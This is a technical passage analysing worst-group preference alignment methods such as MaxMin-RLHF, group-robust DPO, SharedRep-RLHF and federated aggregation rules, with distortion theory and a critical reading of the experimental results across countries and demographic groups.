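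The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF helps small groups is stronger, because its win rate for group B is higher than the 10:1 model's in all three tests, by 15, 10 and 11 points. The average difference of 12 points is about twice its standard error if the tests are independent.

Excluding ties can also make gains look larger. Jang and colleagues calculate the win rate by dividing wins by wins plus losses. If half of all comparisons were ties, a win rate of 57.8% would mean that the trained model won on 29% of prompts and lost on 21%.

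A more basic problem is that GPT-4 both chose the training responses and judged the results, so a model can learn features that GPT-4 associates with friendliness but people do not. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 24 crowdworkers, using the same 50 prompts that Chakraborty and colleagues later adopted. GPT-4 preferred a model that was simply given the user's preferences in its prompt over one trained with ordinary RLHF, by 62% to 38%. The crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model, by 53% to 47%. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers therefore differed by 15 points on the same comparison, which is more than almost every difference between the methods in the table above.

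### An average that is too good

MaxMin-RLHF has a higher average win rate across the two groups than pooled training on an even mix: 58.8% against 54.0% on P1, 55.3% against 53.9% on P2, and 56.7% against 54.2% on P3. A permitted model with a higher average than the evenly mixed model, whatever its objective, would show that the evenly mixed model had not reached the highest average possible for permitted models.

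Chance may partly explain why all six groups did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the even mix. The six results come from only three pairs of models, so if the two methods were equally good, the probability of this happening would be closer to one in eight than to the one in 64 expected from six independent results.

Pooled training should also fall short systematically, because disagreement about taste can hide agreement about quality. Suppose one response is better than another by 0.5 in shared reward, but its style adds 2 for one group and subtracts 2 for the other. The groups' reward differences are then 2.5 and −1.5, which average 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the better response 92% of the time and the second group 18%. If the groups are the same size, the better response wins 55% of pooled comparisons, from which the reward model learns a difference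 of only 0.21. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives the better response 61% of the time, instead of the 73% that a difference of 0.5 would produce.

Separate reward models avoid this dilution because each fits a group whose members agree. MaxMin-RLHF both fits separate reward models and maximizes the lowest reward instead of the average, so the higher average could come entirely from using separate models. A direct test would train another model to maximize the average of the same separate rewards, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

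### How far pooled training can miss the best average

Gölz and colleagues study this shortfall in general. They apply the distortion ratio to the whole population, dividing the best average satisfaction available within the same KL distance of the reference by the trained model's average. Their theorems give the worst case under the same assumptions as those of Brodkey and colleagues, so $\beta$ now stands for how consistently people choose, and $D(\beta)$ is the same function as before:

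| | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $D(\beta)$ | At least $D(\beta)$ |
| Nash learning | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |
| Pooled RLHF | More than $D(\beta)$, at most $D(\beta)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

Nash learning looks for a model that no other permitted model beats in head-to-head comparisons across the population.

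The first row reflects information that the comparisons do not contain. Suppose 9.4% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other. The remaining 90.6% get 0 from the special response and 0.05 from each of the others. At $\beta=4$, the many weak preferences balance the few strong ones, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has about twice the average satisfaction of any other, but it cannot be identified from any number of these comparisons.

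The bottom right entry has a different cause. Take three responses and a 6% minority, again with $\beta=4$:

| Response | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Average | Share of comparisons won against $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.235 | 7.5% |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 7.6% |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | |

If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve $c$, the reward model ranks $b$ just above $a$. This would be harmless if the trained model could give $c$. But suppose the reference model almost never gives $c$, and the KL limit stops the trained model from giving it much more often while letting it shift freely between $a$ and $b$. Training then settles on $b$, which gives about a quarter of the average satisfaction that $a$ does. People would choose $a$ over $b$ 69% of the time, but the data include almost no comparisons between the two. In a similar construction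 at $\beta=8$, average satisfaction falls by a factor of about 100.

The example needs annotators to spend most of their time on a response that the model hardly ever produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch. The proof covers RLHF with clipped rewards, where the reward model's scores cannot exceed a set limit. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the preference data to its frequency under the reference model. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a $B$ of about 3. In a representative range of KL penalties, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\beta B$. When the two distributions match, pooled RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

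*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF fail, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This fairly corrects the more alarming reading of the earlier theorem. But a constant factor can still be large compared with a price of fairness of a few percent.

The Tulu2 experiments probably had a considerable mismatch. In Jang and colleagues' procedure, a larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote the candidate responses under instructions such as to be unfriendly. The much smaller model being trained would rarely write that way unprompted. This is a reason not to assume that pooled training found the best average, though it doesn't prove that distortion explains the 54.2%, since the theorems describe worst cases.

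### What a weak baseline does to the price

Anyone who takes the evenly mixed P3 model as the average optimum gets a price of fairness of

$$\frac{54.2-56.7}{54.2} \approx -4.5\%$$

The real price cannot be negative. If $\delta$ is the baseline's own distortion, then

$$1-\text{true price} = \frac{1-\text{measured price}}{\delta}$$

For the P3 result this gives:

| Best attainable average, relative to the pooled model | True price |
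|---|---|
| 5% higher | 0.5% |
| 10% higher | 5.0% |
| 15% higher | 9.1% |

The experiment is compatible with any of these rows. A negative measured price shows that the baseline could have been better, and the true price depends on how much better.

Weighting the two groups equally also favors a small loss in average win rate from worst-group alignment, as it did in the basic model. A population with groups of unequal size is a harder test, which we can approximate by reweighting the published win rates. If group A has ten times as many users as group B, MaxMin-RLHF averages 57.7% on P1 and 57.6% on P3, higher than any of the pooled models. On P2, the model trained on a 2:1 mix averages 55.2%, against 54.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. This implies a relative loss of about 1%, which is the only loss in these results and is far smaller than the sampling error.

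A better baseline would maximize the average of the separate reward models, weighted by group size. Nash learning is an alternative when researchers don't know who belongs to which group, but at $\beta=2$ it guarantees only an average within 24% of the best. Researchers who have only anonymous comparisons may therefore be unable to tell whether worst-group training lowers the average by 2% or 10%, even with a good method and unlimited data.

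### Too little data on a small group

The pooled models learned from lopsided data, while MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Real minorities usually supply fewer comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data shrank. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data, the same share as in the original experiment, to be served nearly as well as the majority.

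The explanation is statistical. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the minority's bound is about ten times as large as it would be if its model were trained on all of them.

Such errors can hurt both groups. In the basic model, the majority is 80% of people and one prompt in ten is contested. If the majority's reward model is perfect but the minority's picks the wrong response on 20% of prompts, the groups appear to disagree on 26% of prompts, and most of these conflicts are imaginary. Worst-group training splits the apparent conflicts evenly, so on half of the imaginary ones it gives a response that neither group wants. The majority's satisfaction is then 0.87 and the minority's is 0.85, below the 0.90 the minority gets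 from average training. Average satisfaction is about 12% lower than under average training, compared with 3% lower when both reward models are accurate. The actual damage should be smaller, because reward models make most of their mistakes on close calls, where little is at stake.

*SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning what the groups have in common from everyone's data. It uses a low-rank reward model like the one described earlier, except that each group's weights on the shared directions must be nonnegative and add up to one. Its proven error bound depends on the size of the whole dataset rather than the group's part. This seems too optimistic for very small groups, because a group's weights must still be learned from its own comparisons, and if it has none, the data don't constrain its weights.

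The experiments compared the two approaches on movie reviews and on grade school math problems. In the review task, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority gave sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. In the math task, both groups gave a correct answer a weight of 20%. The majority gave the rest to brevity, and the minority to explanations that proceed by guiding questions. The minority's average scores were:

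| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared directions | Math, separate models | Math, shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A worst-group model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math. All these models are trained for the same objective, so the shortfall comes from imperfectly learned preferences rather than from conflict between groups. Shared directions help most when the minority is small. In the math task, where the groups have less in common, separate models do better once the minority supplies 15% of the data. The math scores are also erratic. With separate models, a 1% minority did better than a 5% or 10% one, which suggests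 that chance variation between training runs is larger than the reported margins of error (at most 0.004).

Developers also need extra comparisons to determine which group is worst off. The paper calls this additional data requirement the price of the maximin objective. In its bound, the number of extra comparisons grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups in how random their ideal models' responses are. The paper treats this as equivalent to a gap in reward. Halving $\Delta$ requires about 16 times as many extra comparisons. The bound may exaggerate the practical difficulty, because protecting the wrong one of two nearly tied groups should do little harm. In the basic model, the best solution makes both groups equally satisfied, so there is no single worst-off group to find.

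The 2026 version of *SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that more data would not remove the ambiguity about each group's zero point. It fixes the zero point by assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of known features of the response, with no constant term. A response whose features are all zero then counts as equally good for every group, which users' choices cannot confirm.

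## Training on the opinions of countries and demographic groups

A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF gives every group the same answers because its prompts don't identify who is asking. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt in their method, group-robust preference optimization. Later papers cite both methods as early forms of worst-group training, but with the group named, the model can give different answers to two groups with opposite opinions, so neither has to compromise. Average satisfaction may still fall, but only because the model learns some groups' preferences less well than others'.

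### Weighting groups by their loss

The method builds on direct preference optimization and treats changes in the model's own probabilities as the reward. If group $g$ chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}\right]\right)$$

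where $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name added. The loss is low if training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. With $L_g$ as the average loss over the comparisons from group $g$, the method solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_g\; L_g(\pi)$$

The algorithm gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$, and the weights add up to one. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset, and note its group $g$.
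2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta (N/N_g)\ell}$, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
3. Update the model to reduce the loss on this comparison, multiplying the size of the update by $(N/N_g)\,\alpha_g$.

Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often.

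Suppose one group supplies 800 of 1,000 comparisons and the other supplies 200. Both weights start at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The algorithm draws a comparison from the smaller group with a loss of 1.2, which means that the model gives the group's actual choice a probability of only 30%. The smaller group's weight becomes

$$0.5 \times e^{0.1 \times 5 \times 1.2} = 0.5 \times e^{0.6} \approx 0.91$$

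and rescaling brings it to $0.91/(0.91+0.50) \approx 0.65$. The larger group's weight falls to 0.35, and the algorithm multiplies the model's update by $5 \times 0.65 \approx 3.2$. If the algorithm had instead drawn a comparison from the larger group with a loss of 0.4, that group's weight would have risen only to 0.51. Over many draws the effects of size cancel out, so the weights follow the groups' losses and not the amount of data they supply.

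Small groups still slow the algorithm down. For a model that trains only its last layer, Ramesh and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The limit is higher when the smallest group makes up less of the data. If that group's share is 1% instead of 20%, reaching the same limit takes 20 times as many rounds.

### Why naming the group removes the conflict

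When the prompt names the group, the answers that one group receives place no restriction on the answers that another receives. A developer can therefore maximize each group's satisfaction separately, which gives both the highest average and the highest minimum. Ramesh and colleagues prove this for training with a KL penalty. The best model under either objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_g)\, e^{r(x_g,y)/\beta}$$

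and the formula contains no group weights. They conclude that protecting the worst-off group at this stage brings no benefit, which is why they apply the worst-group rule to the loss, where the model learns what each group prefers.

On the survey question about democracy and the economy, worst-group training lowered average satisfaction from 0.62 to 0.50 when a chatbot had to give Americans and Russians the same answer in an evenly mixed population. If the prompt names the country, the chatbot can favor democracy for Americans and the economy for Russians. This satisfies 59% of Americans and 83% of Russians, an average of 0.71, and no other pair of answers satisfies more people in either country. Average and worst-group training both lead to this pair, so worst-group training no longer lowers average satisfaction. Naming the country doesn't resolve disagreement within it, so the other 41%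 of Americans still get an answer they disagree with.

In practice, the groups share one model with limited capacity and data. Some groups' preferences are harder to learn, and some supply fewer examples. Worst-group weighting can shift training toward those groups, which may make the model fit the others less well.

As with satisfaction scores, a group can also look badly served because its members disagree. If a group splits 60–40 on every comparison, its average loss cannot fall below 0.67, while a group that splits 95–5 can reach 0.20. The algorithm therefore keeps favoring the more divided group.

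### Five countries in GlobalOpinionQA

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of questions per country ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the possible answers, and the model replied with a letter. The researchers first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, then trained it on comparisons between that answer and another chosen at random.

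The researchers used identity preference optimization for this second stage. It is a variant of direct preference optimization that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and the rejected response instead of widening it without limit. They ran the ordinary and the worst-group version five times each. The worst-group version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy for the worst-served country, and a smaller difference between the best- and worst-served countries. Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the model ranks the popular answer above the other one. The paper charts these results without stating the values, and it gives no average across countries, so it does not show whether helping the worst-served country lowered average performance. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately and used a learning rate twice as high for the worst-group one, so the group weights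 may not explain the whole improvement.

Two countries, identified only as groups 2 and 5, gained weight during training. They had the lowest accuracy before the comparisons began, which the researchers attribute to the original model having learned less about those countries' opinions. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two are Egypt and Japan. In that case, a lack of data probably didn't cause their low accuracy, since Japan had the most questions and Egypt had nearly as many as Nigeria.

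The correct answers to these prompts don't conflict between groups, because a Nigerian and an Egyptian who ask what most Nigerians think should get the same answer, whatever their own opinions are. The test therefore measures how evenly a model learns facts about five countries. The comparisons also ignore the size of each majority, so a country that splits 51–49 counts the same as one that splits 90–10.

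### Artificial groups

The paper's tests on artificial data have two groups and eight possible responses to each prompt. A prompt consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1. The model scores responses by four features, with one set of feature weights for both groups, and learns from 300 comparisons. The researchers made the groups unequal in three ways:

- They gave one group 20% of the data and the other 80%.
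- They kept the sizes equal but made one group harder to learn, by having it compare similar responses while the other compared very different ones.
- They did both.

They compared the worst-group method with ordinary training and with a simpler correction that only reweights comparisons by group size. The simpler correction did almost as well as the worst-group method when the groups differed only in size. When the groups also differed in difficulty, the worst-group method did clearly better, because reweighting by size doesn't correct for difficulty.

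The paper presents the two groups as having distinct preferences, but the published formulas for the main design imply otherwise. For response $y$, numbered from 0 to 7, let $a = 1 + y/8$, $C = \cos \pi x_1 + \cos \pi x_2$ and $S = \sin \pi x_1 + \sin \pi x_2$. The reward then works out to

$$r = aC + \frac{3S}{a}$$

for both groups. They agree about every response to every prompt. The design only lists the features in a different order for each group, so the model's single set of weights cannot fit both. The main tests therefore show what worst-group weighting does when a model is too limited to learn two encodings of the same preferences.

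An additional design does contain disagreement. It uses the same features for both groups, so the model cannot tell them apart, and their rewards are

$$r_1 = aC + \frac{3S}{a}, \qquad r_2 = 3aC + \frac{S}{a}$$

If prompts are spread evenly over all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the groups' favorite responses differ on about a third of the prompts. In this design, when the groups differed in difficulty, the worst-group version of direct preference optimization chose better responses for the worst-served group than any other method. The worst-group version of identity preference optimization did worse than the ordinary version, even though its worst-group loss on unseen comparisons was lower. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A lower loss for the worst-off group therefore does not prove that the group gets better answers.

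Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage over standard training when groups supply equal data and are equally hard to learn. This is expected when the prompt names the group, because there is then no imbalance between groups to correct. When everyone gets the same answer, worst-group training can still help even if the groups are equally hard to learn, because average training favors even a slim majority.

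### Choosing a point between average and worst case

Developers who find the worst-group objective too strict can mix it with the average one. Ramesh and colleagues introduce a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and minimize

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight for each group, such as its share of users. At $\chi=0$ this is average training, and at $\chi=1$ it is worst-group training. In between, a group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, so the parameter limits how far the weights can move. With an 80% majority and $\chi=0.25$, the minority's weight always stays between 0.15 and 0.40. The partial protection that Khalaf and colleagues proposed for lotteries limits the shift in a similar way.

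In an artificial test where the groups differed in size and difficulty, raising $\chi$ lowered the loss of the worst-served group and raised the average loss. The test appears to use the main design, in which the groups have identical rewards. If so, the trade-off came entirely from the model's limits and the unequal data, not from disagreement between the groups.

### One answer for many countries

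Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, used similar survey data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated each country in GlobalOpinionQA as a group. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) added demographic groups from OpinionQA and two more models. The prompts ask what "a typical group" would choose rather than naming one, so every group judges the same answer and their opinions can conflict.

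The training is federated, so each group's data stay with the group. A server sends out the model's answers, each group returns a score for every answer, and the server combines the scores into one reward. The groups compute their scores with a small model that predicts a group's survey answers from a few examples, because many countries never answered many of the survey questions. If its predictions make countries more alike than they are, the experiments understate the conflict between them.

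In the first of two tasks, the model predicts what share of a group chooses each answer, and its score depends on how close the prediction is to the actual shares. In the second, it ranks the answers by popularity. With four answers, it earns 4 points for getting first place right, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, and the total is divided by 10.

The researchers compared several ways to combine the scores. Averaging counts every group equally, whatever its population. The minimum rule uses only the lowest score for each question. The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups with low past scores:

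$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}, \qquad \text{reward} = \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

Here $r_g$ is the group's score for the current answer, $h_g$ is a running average of its past scores, and $n$ is the number of groups. A group with a running average of 0.80 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.90.

Both studies also report a fairness index, which measures how equal the groups' scores are on each question:

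$$\text{index} = \text{average over questions of } \frac{1}{1+(\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

The index measures how equal the scores are, but not how high they are. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 give an index of 0.98, while two scores of 0.2 give the maximum of 1.

The 2025 study used one model, Gemma-2-2B, and also tried a maximum rule, which uses only the highest score. These results come from training on the measures shown:

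| Rule | Shares: average distance | Shares: worst group's distance | Shares: index | Ranking: average score | Ranking: worst group's score | Ranking: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

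Averaging, the minimum rule and the adaptive rule are practically tied for the shares, where a lower distance is better. On the ranking task, the adaptive rule's worst-group score is 0.45 in Srewa and colleagues' table, slightly below the 0.47 from plain averaging. They report the worst-group score as 0.61, but their table lists that figure as the rule's average score.

The maximum rule's results give reason not to read much into small differences between the rules. This rule bases the reward only on the group that likes an answer most, yet on the ranking task it led to a slightly better score for the worst-off group than the minimum rule did. In another set of runs with a different ranking measure as the reward, the maximum rule had the best average score (0.53) and the best worst-group score (0.44) of all four rules. Either the countries agree so much that the choice of rule hardly matters,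 or chance differences between training runs are larger than the effect of the rule.

The 2026 study covers more models. Each cell gives the average score, the worst group's score and the fairness index, and higher is better for all three:

| Task and model | Averaging | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 / 0.97 | 0.834 / 0.808 / 1.00 | 0.861 / 0.843 / 1.00 |
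| Countries, shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 / 0.97 | 0.826 / 0.801 / 1.00 | 0.848 / 0.834 / 1.00 |
| Countries, shares, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 / 0.97 | 0.810 / 0.786 / 1.00 | 0.824 / 0.809 / 1.00 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 / 0.85 | 0.475 / 0.420 / 0.87 | 0.511 / 0.461 / 0.89 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 / 0.85 | 0.451 / 0.431 / 0.85 | 0.536 / 0.487 / 0.88 |
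| Countries, ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 / 0.78 | 0.422 / 0.409 / 0.82 | 0.442 / 0.429 / 0.82 |
| US groups, shares, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 / 0.96 | 0.858 / 0.828 / 0.99 | 0.872 / 0.842 / 0.99 |
| US groups, shares, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 / 0.96 | 0.856 / 0.811 / 0.99 | 0.872 / 0.841 / 0.99 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 / 0.68 | 0.500 / 0.312 / 0.71 | 0.503 / 0.315 / 0.71 |
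| US groups, ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 / 0.65 | 0.434 / 0.294 / 0.68 | 0.499 / 0.285 / 0.72 |
| US groups, ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 / 0.62 | 0.428 / 0.237 / 0.65 | 0.450 / 0.230 / 0.70 |

In the remaining case, predicting US groups' answer shares with Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule had a higher average (0.823) than the adaptive rule (0.780).

Srewa and colleagues report that the adaptive rule improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure matches the Gemma ranking result for countries, where the worst-country score is 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule. But the score was 0.434 before any training, so most of the 28% comes from avoiding the drop that averaging caused. The adaptive rule's gain over the untrained model is 6%.

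When the three models predict countries' answer shares, each one's fairness index is exactly 0.0300 higher under the minimum rule than under averaging, even though the groups' average scores are no closer together. The paper doesn't explain this odd pattern, which is a reason to rely on the scores instead of the index.

### Why the minimum rule served the worst group badly

The minimum rule should be best for the worst-off group, yet the adaptive rule gave that group a higher score in all six country results. Part of the explanation is that the minimum rule pursues a different goal. It takes the minimum on each question, while the reported worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions. Suppose there are two questions and two groups:

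| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First question, bold answer | 1 | 0.3 |
| First question, compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second question, bold answer | 0.3 | 1 |
| Second question, compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The minimum rule picks the compromise answer on both questions, so each group averages 0.5. Two bold answers would give each group an average of 0.65. The rule makes both groups worse off because it prevents them from accepting a loss on one question in return for a larger gain on the other. Better training would not help.

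The minimum rule also gives the model a noisier reward than averaging does. The groups' scores come from imperfect predictions, and the lowest score is often low because of an error. If eight groups' scores have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, averaging reduces the typical error to 35% of the original, while taking the minimum reduces it only to 61%. Srewa and colleagues add that the minimum rule discards the information in every other group's score, and that learning may stall once the worst-off group has improved.

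In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related way for training to stall. Some methods reject any update that makes one of several objectives worse. They can stop early where the objectives conflict, even if a better solution for all of them lies beyond a temporary loss for one. The paper's alternative reduces the penalty for harming one objective when the others gain enough. In a test that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be helpful and harmless, this method scored 1.93 for helpfulness and 0.18 for harmlessness on the reward models' scales, against 1.72 and −0.33 for a stricter method. Because the stricter method scored lower on both, its shortfall came from the optimizer, not from an unavoidable trade-off. The objectives here are qualities of an answer, but the same thing could happen with groups of people.

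Comparing models on both their average score and their worst group's score helps separate such failures from losses caused by conflict between groups. If conflict alone limits what a model can do, raising the worst group's score must lower the average. When one model beats another on both scores, the second has fallen short of what was possible, and protecting the worst group doesn't explain its lower average. The adaptive rule beats the minimum rule on both scores in all six country results.

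Averaging fails this test too, much as pooled training did against MaxMin-RLHF, because the adaptive rule had the higher average in all six cases. By the end of training on countries' answer shares, the adaptive rule had become plain averaging, since it switches to averaging whenever the fairness index reaches 0.99. Even before the switch, a group with a past score of 0.84 would get only 1.2 times the weight of one with 0.86. Such a small difference in weights can hardly explain why Gemma's average was 0.861 with the adaptive rule and 0.839 with averaging. The table gives no margins of error, and chance differences between runs may account for much of the gap.

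The table does show a trade-off in seven comparisons between two rules, where the rule with the higher worst-group score has the lower average. Five of the seven come from the ranking task for US groups. The worst group gained most from switching Llama from averaging to the minimum rule on that task, which raised the worst-group score from 0.270 to 0.294 and lowered the average from 0.475 to 0.434, a loss of 9%. Compared with the adaptive rule, which had the highest average (0.499), the minimum rule raised the worst-group score by only 0.009 and lowered the average by 13%. On the ranking task for countries, the same switch lowered Llama's average by 14%, but the adaptive rule beat both rules on both scores, so that loss was avoidable. The worst group gained at most 0.024 in the seven cases, so all of them may be due to chance.

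The choice of groups also keeps the loss in average score from worst-group training low. In the basic model, this loss was zero for two groups of equal weight, and these studies weight all groups equally. Predicting how people answer the democracy question would be a harder test if 80% of users were American and 20% Russian. Suppose the score is one minus the difference between the predicted share and the true one. Average training predicts the American share and scores 0.92 on average. Worst-group training predicts a share halfway between the two countries' and scores 0.79, a loss of about 14%.

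The 2026 study charts individual scores for eight US groups: Protestants, conservatives, men, people with incomes above $100,000, Southerners, white people, people without a high school diploma, and Republicans. These groups overlap heavily, and neither Democrats nor liberals are among them. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would test political conflict much more directly.

### Varying conflict while holding the rest fixed

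The two tasks in these studies come close to an experiment on conflict, because the same small difference in opinion can allow a compromise under one task's scoring but not under the other's. Suppose 36% of people in one country choose answer A and 34% choose B, while in another country the figures are reversed, and the remaining 30% split between C and D in the same way in both. A prediction of 35% for both A and B is almost perfect for each country. A ranking has to put A or B first, so it scores 1.0 with one country and 0.3 with the other.

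The gap between the average and the worst group's score is larger for rankings. With averaging, it is 0.11 for Gemma on countries, compared with 0.03 for answer shares. But ranking is also harder to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflict. Comparing the three artificial designs of Ramesh and colleagues has the same problem. The share of prompts on which the two groups' favorites differ ranges from none to at least half, but what the model can detect about the group also varies across the designs.

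Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, tested a method that leaves the model unchanged. It generates several possible continuations of an answer and picks the best one under the weights least favorable to it. They raised the number of objectives from two to ten, using values such as autonomy, justice and compassion. The lowest reward fell as they added objectives, both with their method and with equal weights, and the gap between the two stayed about the same.

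More objectives don't necessarily mean more conflict, though. Adding an objective can lower an answer's minimum score but can't raise it. When Son and colleagues added the objectives in reverse order, the lowest reward was already much lower with two objectives. They concluded that a single difficult objective probably caused the drop at ten.

None of these experiments tests the same method at several controlled levels of conflict. Researchers could simulate an 80% majority and a 20% minority, and reverse the minority's preferences on none, 10%, 30% or all of the prompts. The prompts, the data per group and the consistency of the choices would stay the same. At each level, they would train one model for the average and another for the worst-off group, using the same reward models and KL limit. If the responses allow no compromise and the KL penalty is weak, the basic two-group model predicts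 that training for the worst-off group would lower the average reward by 0%, 3.1%, 9.6% and 37.5%, respectively.

In a second set of runs, the prompt would name the group. The predicted loss from conflict is then zero at every level, so any remaining loss would come from the optimizer, the data or the model's limited capacity. Subtracting this remaining loss from the loss in the first set would give a rough estimate of the loss due to conflict alone.
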